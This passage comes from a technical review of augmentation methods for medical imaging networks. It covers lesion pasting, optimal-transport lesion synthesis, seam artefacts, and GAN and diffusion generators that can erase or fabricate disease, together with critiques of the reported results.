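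| Old strokes, 22 | 0.419 | 0.426 | 0.246 | 0.548 |
| Recent strokes, 169 | 0.749 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.764 |
| Recent strokes, 21 | 0.648 | 0.570 | 0.077 | 0.713 |

CarveMix helped most when scans were scarce. The comparison with CutMix is not a fair test of lesion awareness, because this version of CutMix pasted a block of one scan into another but averaged the two masks everywhere. The mask therefore did not match the image, and CutMix's low scores show how much a wrong mask can reduce performance.

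Teo and Punithakumar applied their version of CarveMix to 1,453 stroke scans from 55 centres. Dice was 0.648 after 500 passes of training, compared with an estimated 0.630 without pasting. The estimate comes from the midpoint of a 1,000-pass run, and they acknowledge that a matched run is still needed. The comparison favours CarveMix, because networks usually improve as the learning rate falls. The rate had fallen gradually to zero by the end of the CarveMix run, but was still about half its initial value at the midpoint of the longer run. The longer run eventually reached 0.663 without any pasting.

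Copying lesions into spinal cord scans did not help when few annotated scans were available. Walsh and colleagues trained networks to find multiple sclerosis lesions and scored them by FROC, the average share of lesions found at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 false alarms per scan. With 17 annotated scans, training on real lesions alone scored 0.439, while the copying methods CarveMix and LesionMix scored 0.405 and 0.404. With 145 scans, LesionMix did better than every other method in the study. The researchers suggest that when the copied lesions come from few scans, the network overfits to their brightness patterns.

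Their method, LesionSCynth, takes only the shape of a real lesion and brightens the healthy tissue within that shape by a random factor. The factor is based on the contrast of the lesions in the training set, so the result is always brighter than its surroundings. With 17 scans, LesionSCynth scored 0.460. Its lead over real lesions alone was not statistically significant on this measure, but it was significant for the share of lesions found at one false alarm per scan. Without real lesions, LesionSCynth scored only 0.224.

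### New shapes by optimal transport

Most pasting methods reuse the shapes of existing lesions. Trombetta and Lartizien (2026), in *OTLesMix*, create intermediate ones. Their method relies on optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost. For two lesions made up of points $a_m$ and $b_n$, the cost is

$$\text{OT}(A,B) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{m,n} \pi_{mn}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|a_m - b_n\|^2$$

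where $\pi_{mn}$ is the amount of mass that moves from $a_m$ to $b_n$. Each lesion has a total mass of 1, whatever its size. The new lesion *B* is the shape that minimises

$$\lambda\,\text{OT}(A_1, B) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{OT}(A_2, B)$$

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the originals are discs with radii of 4 and 8 mm and λ is 0.5, the result is a disc with a radius of 6 mm, halfway between them. Irregular lesions give irregular intermediate shapes.

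To fill the shape, the program finds the optimal transport from the new lesion to one of the originals and gives each new pixel the brightness of its matching point. It then smooths the edge and pastes the lesion into a scan.

Trombetta and Lartizien trained nnU-Net on 200 brain slices from 37 tumour patients in BraTS, 100 stroke volumes from ATLAS and 50 from ISLES, another stroke dataset. Every version again included standard augmentation.

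| Added training images | BraTS, whole tumour | ATLAS | ISLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.458 | 0.688 |
| Mixup | 0.806 | 0.437 | 0.663 |
| CutMix | 0.819 | 0.481 | 0.698 |
| CarveMix | 0.825 | 0.485 | 0.708 |
| OTLesMix | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.717 |

OTLesMix came first on all three, but its lead over CarveMix was only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The researchers report that the differences are statistically significant, but their tests account only for variation between test images, not between training runs. The 10,000 tumour test slices come from about 330 patients, so they are not independent. CutMix, which does not use the lesion's location, achieved more than half of OTLesMix's gain in two of the three columns. Much of the benefit may therefore come from mixing scans rather than from using the lesion's location.

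Generating a 3D example takes one to three minutes. The method can also give a lesion an unrealistic texture, especially if the two original scans come from different scanners.

### Impossible places and missing side effects

A point halfway between two plausible lesion sites may not be plausible. If one lesion lies 40 mm to the left of the brain's midline and the other 40 mm to the right, averaging their positions puts the new lesion on the midline, where there may be only fluid. Trombetta and Lartizien delete any part of a new lesion that lands on the skull, in fluid or on an existing lesion. They applied this rule to the competing methods too, so it does not explain OTLesMix's lead. The rule still permits a lesion in any solid brain tissue, including places where the disease does not occur.

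Teo and Punithakumar centre each pasted stroke on a voxel that the mask marks as lesion-free. In a stroke mask, these voxels include fluid spaces as well as healthy tissue. Strokes and fluid can look alike on the type of MRI they used, so a lesion pasted into fluid could be nearly invisible but still be marked as a lesion in the mask.

Disease also changes the tissue around it. A round tumour 30 mm across has a volume of about 14 ml, and inside the skull it pushes the surrounding brain aside and may shift the midline. Pasting in the same tumour replaces 14 ml of healthy brain and leaves everything around it in place. Swelling is easier to transfer, because the BraTS masks include the swollen tissue and the program can move it along with the tumour. A later version of the method, *CarveMix* (2023), also models the displacement that a brain tumour causes. Old strokes have the opposite effect,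 because dead tissue shrinks.

The mask of a pasted tumour is still correct without these side effects, so segmentation may suffer little. But the network sees many tumours that haven't displaced the tissue around them, which makes displacement a less useful clue. It could then miss a tumour so faint that the shifted tissue is its clearest sign. A label such as "midline shift" would also be wrong for the pasted copy.

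### Learning the seam

If every pasted piece contains a lesion, a network can lower its training loss by detecting the seams around the pieces. It may then learn less about the disease itself and do worse on real scans, which have no seams. *MSRepaint* shows abrupt brightness changes around some CarveMix lesions. The radiologists' failure to spot inserted breast lesions is only partly reassuring, because a network may detect traces of blending that people can't see.

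A study of fetal ultrasound shows how pasting can mislead a network. Athalye and Arnaout (2023), in *Domain-guided data augmentation for deep learning on medical imaging*, trained networks to recognise five standard views used in screening the fetal heart, plus a "non-target" class for everything else. Only the chest determines the view, so the program pasted the chest from one image into another:

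1. Find the chest with a segmentation model and fit a circle to it, rejecting shapes that are far from round.
2. Resize the donor's chest to fit the hole in the second image.
3. Turn it by a random angle and paste it.
4. Give the new image the donor's label.

The program could do this with 85% to 93% of the images in most target classes but only 41% of non-target images, many of which show no chest. As a result, about four fifths of the training images without a seam were non-target. The test images had no seams either, and the network classified too many of them as non-target. When the researchers balanced altered and unaltered images across the classes, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 83.1% to 85.3% on specialist heart scans but barely changed on routine scans (74.4% and 74.6%).

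With the same balancing, standard augmentation did better on specialist scans and pasting did better on routine ones.

| Test images | Standard augmentation | Pasted chests | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist heart scans | 86.9% | 85.3% | 93.4% |
| Routine scans | 72.4% | 74.6% | 79.3% |

Pasting also led to 20% fewer false alarms on routine scans (626 compared with 779). However, the group's original model, which used standard augmentation without this balancing scheme, beat both versions. The experiment shows that pasted images can be valid training data, but it does not justify replacing a good standard recipe.

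A visible edge is not always harmful. In the LesionSCynth study, simply brightening the lesion's shape left an obvious step in brightness at its border. Fading the brightness towards the edge and blurring the result made the lesion look more realistic but did not improve the scores. The networks also trained on real lesions, which may have kept them from relying on the step.

A developer can test for the problem by pasting healthy tissue in the same way, with an empty mask, and counting how often the network marks it as a lesion. Adding such examples to the training data would make seams an unreliable sign of a lesion. Trombetta and Lartizien mention an earlier method, SelfMix, that combines healthy regions as well as lesions.

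### The cost of outlines

Outlining the lesions in a single 3D scan can take several hours, according to Trombetta and Lartizien. Segmentation training needs these outlines anyway, so augmentation that uses them adds no outlining work. Pasting lesions can also reduce the number of annotated scans needed. On old strokes, CarveMix, a pasting method, reached a Dice score of 0.548 with 22 annotated scans, while the usual augmentation alone reached 0.499 with 43 scans and 0.567 with 85.

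For classification, a radiologist can label a scan "tumour present" far faster than they can outline the tumour. Protecting every lesion would require an outline for every diseased scan, but pasting requires outlines only for the scans that lesions are copied from. A few dozen outlined scans could therefore supply lesions for a much larger collection of healthy scans, though the spinal cord results suggest that copying so few lesions can make a network perform worse.

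## Images made by generative models

A generative model trained on real images creates new lesions or whole new scans, whereas pasting reuses lesions from real patients. The results can be more varied than a few dozen copied lesions, but a fully generated image doesn't come from a patient, so nobody can look up the diagnosis when its label is in doubt.

### How a generated scan gets its label

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into an image, and the discriminator *D* estimates the chance that an image is real. Training looks for

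$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ln D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator learns to give real images high scores and generated images low scores, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator scores highly.

Most recent work uses diffusion models instead. Oda (2026), in *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image*, describes how they work. Training adds noise to real scans, and a network learns to remove it. With $x_0$ as the scan and ε as random noise, the noisy version at step *t* is

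$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises. The network receives $x_t$ and predicts ε, and the loss is the average squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, typically in about 1,000 steps.

This loss weights every pixel equally. A 100-pixel lesion covers only 0.04% of a 512 by 512 image, so a model can reach a low loss and still draw small lesions badly.

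Developers steer either type of model with a condition, and the condition then supplies the label.

| Condition | Example | Label of the new image |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | "bone metastases" | the same class |
| Text | a radiologist's summary of the findings | the findings in the text |
| Mask | an outline of where the lesion should be | the same outline |
| Another scan | an MRI of the same patient with other settings | the label of that scan |

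*A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) follows this scheme for tasks from naming diseases to outlining ribs, pairing each generated X-ray with its condition and adding the pairs to the real data. Ordinary augmentation needs the true label to survive the alteration. Here the requirement is

$$y(G(z,c)) = c$$

for a condition *c*. If the developer asks for a tumour and the image has none, the result is lesion erasure. A tumour in an image generated as "healthy" is lesion fabrication.

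### The CycleGAN experiment of 2018

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave an early demonstration that generative models can both erase and invent disease, in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They studied CycleGAN, a GAN that translates images from one collection into the style of another without needing matching pairs, and used it to turn FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans. FLAIR and T1 are MRI settings that show the same tissue with different brightness.

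The discriminator compares translated scans with real ones from the target collection, so it can use any difference between the two, including how many show a tumour. Suppose half of the FLAIR slices contain a tumour but only 10% of the T1 slices do, and the translator preserves every tumour. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and translated T1 slices, the share of tumour slices that are real is

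$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

A tumour is therefore evidence that a slice was translated. The translator can match the target collection only by removing four fifths of the tumours. If 90% of the target slices have tumours instead, it has to add a tumour to four fifths of the healthy slices.

Cohen and colleagues started with 1,700 slices from a dataset of synthetic brain MRI, half healthy and half with tumours. They used 1,400 to build training sets and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour slices in the target collection from 0% to 100% in 11 steps and trained three models at each step, one for each of these losses:

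- CycleGAN's loss, with the source collection fixed at half healthy and half tumours.
- The loss of a conditional GAN, whose discriminator also sees the source scan. This needs matching pairs, so the mix changed in both collections.
- The average absolute difference between each translated pixel and the true one, again with matching pairs and without a discriminator.

A small classifier, used in place of a doctor, labelled each image from the 33 models as showing a tumour or not. With CycleGAN, the classifier detected tumours in a larger share of test images as the share of tumour images in the target collection rose. The conditional GAN was more stable, though its pixel errors still varied with the training mix. The model trained with a plain pixel loss was the most reliable. It failed mainly when training included no tumours, because it then had no examples of how a tumour should look in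 the target style.

The classifier was right on only 80% of the test set, which makes the tumour counts imprecise. If it erred equally often on both kinds of slice, it would label 20% of the images as having tumours even after a translator had erased every tumour. It also missed partial changes. In some examples it detected a tumour at every setting, although the tumour visibly shrank or grew with the target mix.

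CycleGAN includes a safeguard that might seem to rule this out. A second network translates each image back, and the loss includes the difference from the original:

$$\big|f_{b,a}(f_{a,b}(a)) - a\big|$$

Here $f_{a,b}$ translates FLAIR to T1 and $f_{b,a}$ translates back. The first network can erase a tumour but leave a trace of it in pixel changes too faint to notice, and the second network can use that trace to redraw the tumour. The difference between the original FLAIR image and the reconstructed one is then close to zero, although the T1 image has no visible tumour. Even equal proportions of tumours in the FLAIR and T1 training images would not guarantee a faithful translation. In principle, a translator could remove every tumour, add one to every healthy slice and reverse the swap on the way back, and still satisfy both parts of the loss.

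Cohen and colleagues warned doctors against interpreting translated scans directly, but did not discourage their use for augmentation. A doctor with one translated scan cannot tell what is missing, while a developer can test on real scans whether the translated ones helped. But a scan that has lost its tumour in translation still has the wrong label when it is used for augmentation. The researchers call their example a caricature. A developer can avoid the extreme case by making each known disease equally common in the two collections, but cannot do this for diseases that nobody has labelled.

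### Plausible errors and unrelated features

Researchers often call such false features hallucinations. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes defining a hallucination as a plausible error, which is impactful if it affects the task and benign if it does not. One of the paper's examples from generated images is a retinal photograph with two optic discs. The paper classes the checkerboard patterns that some generators leave on tissue images as network artefacts rather than hallucinations, because they are easier to recognise as errors.

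How plausible an artefact looks depends on the viewer. An eye specialist would easily spot an extra optic disc, but a student might not. The definition also separates realism from impact, which depends on the task, because an artefact that fools nobody can still affect a network's training.

Granstedt and colleagues note that conditioning a generative model on a label does not prevent hallucinations in features uncorrelated with that label. Suppose a developer generates chest X-rays from the labels "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and 3% of the training X-rays show a rib fracture. Because the labels don't describe ribs, even a perfect generator would draw fractures at random in about 3% of its images. A poor one might draw them in 10%, or draw only part of a fracture. The pneumonia labels would still be correct, but if another team reused the images as fracture-free examples, the fractures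 would count as fabrications.

In *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy*, Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2025) generated retinal photographs from a person's age group, sex, ethnicity, duration of diabetes and eye disease. When they changed only the ethnicity and kept the starting noise the same, the pigmentation changed as expected, but some images also switched from one eye to the other. This error is harmless for predicting eye disease but matters if a model has to identify which eye is shown.

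### Drawing only the lesion

A developer can limit such side effects by generating only a small part of the scan. Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026), in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, compared a GAN and a diffusion model that draw lesions inside a chosen box on a healthy brain MRI and leave every pixel outside the box unchanged. They built the method to test whether explanation tools highlight the right part of an image, which requires knowing where the lesion is.

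They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained on photographs turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of two sets of images:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower values mean more similar sets.

| Comparison with diseased scans | GAN test | Diffusion test |
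|---|---|---|
| Healthy scans | 41.75 | 5.84 |
| Healthy scans with generated lesions | 41.69 | 7.61 |

By this measure, adding lesions with the GAN brought healthy scans no closer to diseased ones, and adding them with the diffusion model moved the scans slightly further away. The score is a poor measure of the lesions themselves, because the unchanged background dominates it. The "diseased" scans were themselves healthy scans with artificial lesions made from smoothed noise, so the comparison involved no real disease.

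Wilming and colleagues learned more by looking at individual images. They found many convincing lesions, but also faint ones and, in the diffusion model's images, gaps where tissue should have been. A faint lesion with a positive label is another case of erasure, and FID computed on whole images cannot detect it.

Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *PathoSyn*, separate anatomy from disease in the model itself. They describe a scan with a tumour as

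$$x = x_{\text{sub}} + r$$

where $x_{\text{sub}}$ is the patient's anatomy without the tumour and *r* is the change in brightness that the tumour causes. To make a new image, the program

1. removes the tumour region and fills it with an estimate of healthy tissue,
2. generates a new *r* by diffusion, setting it to zero outside the tumour mask after every step,
3. adds *r* to the anatomy, fading it at the edge to avoid a seam.

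The study used 295 brain tumour patients for training, 37 for validation and another 37 for testing. Each augmentation method added the same number of images. The table shows Dice scores for nnU-Net.

| Augmentation | Dice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.780 |
| Conventional | 0.800 |
| Diffusion over the whole image | 0.810 |
| Diffusion that fills a mask | 0.815 |
| PathoSyn with a GAN-based generator | 0.830 |
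| PathoSyn with diffusion | 0.845 |

PathoSyn gained 4.5 points over conventional augmentation, and the paper reports its largest relative gain for small tumours. All the patients came from the same dataset, so the result does not show how the method performs at a new hospital. The surrounding tissue stays in place, as it does with a pasted tumour.

Any method guided by a mask also needs the mask to be in the right place, because a small error in position can make images less useful for training even when their shapes still score well. *Geometrically Constrained Stenosis Editing in Coronary Angiography via Entropic Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a program that draws narrowings into X-ray images of the heart's arteries. When the researchers deliberately displaced the vessel masks that guided it, the Dice score for the edited shapes barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.764, but the average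 precision of a detector trained on the images fell from 0.662 to 0.521.

### Trials at other hospitals

One of the clearest successes comes from bone scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the skeleton. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN on scans of 9,170 patients in Vienna. They then simulated a small hospital with only 181 scans, using data from a centre in Brescia. Of these scans, 11 showed signs of bone metastases.

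A classifier trained on those 181 scans with standard augmentation had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.63 across five test sets, averaging 0.54. Adding 50 generated scans for every real one raised AUROC by 33 points on average. The tests included 7,472 scans from hospitals in Florence, Vienna, Lisbon and China. For signs of cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart, AUROCs were already 0.90 to 0.98 without generated scans, and adding them raised AUROC by 5 points.

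The generator had learned from 1,055 Vienna scans with signs of metastases, while the small hospital had 11. Classifiers trained on generated scans alone did about as well as those trained on the mixture. The method therefore looks like a good way to share the information in a large hospital's data without sharing the patients' scans. The experiment doesn't show that a hospital can turn its own 11 cases into thousands of useful ones. Haberl and colleagues advise caution about the results on the Vienna test scans, because the generator learned from the same hospital's scans. They also didn't compare these classifiers with one trained on the real Vienna scans, which would have shown how much information the generator lost.

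Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, trained a text-guided diffusion model, RoentGen-v2, and their classifiers on the same set of about 67,000 chest X-rays from Boston, so the generator had no data from extra patients. They used the generator to produce 565,154 new images, balanced as far as possible by sex and race. The table shows AUROC on held-out Boston X-rays and four outside collections.

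| Training images | Boston | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.641 |
| Generated only | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.753 | 0.635 |
| Both, mixed together | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.753 | 0.641 |
| Generated first, then real | 0.798 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.781 | 0.683 |

Training on generated images and then on real ones gave the highest score on every collection. In this order, fewer than 10,000 real X-rays were enough to match the classifier trained on all the real ones. Mixing generated and real images did not help on the Boston X-rays but did on three of the four outside collections.

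Finishing with real scans may help by correcting errors the network learned from generated ones. Only about a tenth of the images in the mixture were real. The gain over real data alone is harder to explain, since both approaches used the same patients. The generator also learned from the radiologists' written reports, and it started from Stable Diffusion, a model trained on general images and captions. Either could have supplied information that the classifiers' labels lacked.

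Generated images have also improved segmentation. *Breast Ultrasound Tumor Generation via Mask Generator and Text-Guided Network* (2025) trained a U-Net on one dataset and tested it on another. The Dice score was 62.3% without augmentation, 68.1% with ordinary augmentation, and 80.7% with one generated image for every real one.

Developers may not need a generator built for medical images. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers only on images made with Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, and compared them with models trained on real images. All the tests used real images, and the table shows AUROC.

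| Task | Generated training images | Real training images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, RSNA collection | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia, Chest X-Ray collection | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Kidney stones on CT | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public photographs | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private photographs | 0.663 | 0.628 |

The differences in the first four rows were not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the models perform equally well. For kidney stones, the 95% interval for the model trained on generated images runs from 0.600 to 0.823. Both retinal models did far worse on the private photographs. According to the paper, a general-purpose generator may have seen public test collections during training, so private tests are more reliable.

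The generated X-rays also had watermarks and unusually wide frames. Without cropping, AUROC on the Chest X-Ray collection was only 0.643. The models trained on generated images gave well-calibrated probabilities for pneumonia and kidney stones, but tended to overestimate risk in the other tasks. This would happen if some images labelled "diseased" lacked lesions, or if disease was more common in the training set than in the test set.

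Nderitu and colleagues had less success with a harder task, predicting which people with diabetes would develop eye disease that needs referral within two years. Only about 2% did. Adding two generated positive cases for every real one raised AUROC from 0.827 to 0.845 on other patients from south-east London (p = 0.044), but in Birmingham AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.717 (p = 0.243). The London gain would not be statistically significant after correction for the four alternatives they tested. The Birmingham test had fewer than 60 positive cases, so the drop could also be due to chance.

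### Rare diseases

Generated images are most attractive for rare diseases. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting foundation models for rare eye disease diagnosis*, trained a text-guided diffusion model called EyeDiff on 42,048 eye images. They used it to add images to the smallest classes of existing datasets, then retrained classifiers. Some of the results for small classes were:

| Class | Test images in the class | AUROC before | AUROC after |
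|---|---|---|---|
| Early glaucoma | 87 of 465 | 0.860 | 0.927 |
| Severe diabetic retinopathy | 58 of 1,100 | 0.867 | 0.914 |
| Proliferative diabetic retinopathy | 11 of 526 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Mild diabetic retinopathy | 5 of 103 | 0.772 | 0.817 |

The improvement for early glaucoma is large and is based on a reasonable number of images. The last row is much weaker evidence, because each of the five images accounts for a fifth of the AUROC. These datasets were new to the generator, but each classifier was trained and tested on images from the same dataset, so the table does not measure performance at new hospitals. Repeating real images is a simpler alternative that needs no generator. Over all the classes in the glaucoma dataset, repeating images raised AUROC from 0.950 to 0.954, and EyeDiff raised it to 0.959.

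Developers most need synthetic images of rare diseases, which have the fewest real images for a generator to learn from. In *Diffusion-based skin disease data augmentation with fine-grained detail preservation*, ordinary Stable Diffusion failed to reproduce the borders and colours of vascular skin lesions, one of the rarest classes in the dataset. A modified model that kept more detail did better, but its advantage was smaller for common classes.

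*One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) describes a generator that learns from images of common gut diseases and then makes variations of a single image of a rare one. The researchers report that these variations helped classifiers find more disease at low false-alarm rates. But one image cannot show how a disease varies between patients, so that variation has to come from other diseases, and an expert needs to judge whether the generated images are credible.

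### Safeguards

Some checks come before the generator is trained. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Generative Priors for Pathology Image Synthesis and Segmentation*, had an AI agent score a sample of tissue images for cell content, staining and sharpness. They trained a smaller network to imitate the scores and used it to select 217,030 images from about 14 million. This keeps blurred images and folded tissue out of the generator's training set but does not check any diagnosis.

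After generation, a separate classifier can reject images that do not match their labels. Suppose a fifth of the images generated as "tumour" contain none, and the classifier is right 80% of the time on both kinds. It keeps 64% of all the images correctly and 4% wrongly, so the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to

$$\frac{0.04}{0.64+0.04} \approx 6\%$$

It also throws away a fifth of the images with genuine tumours, probably the faint ones, so strict filtering can leave a set of easy examples.

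The filter has to check whether each generated image matches its disease label. Haberl and colleagues kept a generated scan only if a separate network's classification matched its label, though that network had trained on the same scans as the generator and might make the same mistakes. Moroianu and colleagues checked sex, race and age but not disease. When they ran an existing disease classifier on generated X-rays, its average AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.88 on real ones, so some requested findings were probably missing or unclear. Classifiers can also give bad images good scores. In *Diverse image generation with diffusion models and cross class label learning*, a study of generated bowel polyps, the classifier's score kept improving during one stage of training, while visual inspection and a measure of image similarity indicated that the images were getting worse.

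Experts should check whether generated images match their labels as well as whether they look real. Four physicians could not tell the generated bone scans from real ones (their accuracy was about 48%), but that alone does not show that the scans contained the requested disease. Nderitu and colleagues asked two graders to judge whether retinal photographs showed no retinopathy or mild retinopathy. The graders were right on 95% of the real images and 82% of the generated ones. This gap suggests that some generated images did not match their labels, a more useful finding than the senior grader's perfect score at identifying generated images.

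Images meant to show healthy patients need the same attention. An automatic measure of how well EyeDiff's images matched their text prompts averaged 0.776 for retinal photographs but only 0.274 for the prompt "normal". The measure may handle that word badly, but any signs of disease in those images would be fabricated.

Developers can also limit the share of generated images in the training data. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that there is an optimal ratio of synthetic to real data, and in its experiments performance rose and then fell as the synthetic share grew. In practice, the ratio varies widely. Gains levelled off at one generated image per real one for narrowed arteries, about five for chest X-rays and 50 for bone metastases. The bone scan generator was trained on about 50 times as many patients as the small hospital had, which may explain why so many of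 its images remained useful.

Replacing real images with generated ones is riskier than adding generated images to a real set. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) found that accuracy in grading embryos fell significantly for every generator once generated images replaced more than 60% of the real ones. But in *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, the accuracy of leukaemia classifiers stayed about the same when researchers replaced real images in steps of 10%. Keeping a fixed share of real images in every training batch is a sensible default until a developer has tested replacement on their own task.

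The final test should include only real scans from patients whose images were not used to train the generator. If the generator always produces tumours with a bright rim, a classifier that has learned to rely on the rim will do well on generated test images but miss real tumours without one. A generator can also reproduce parts of its training images, so testing on patients from its training set may overstate the classifier's performance.
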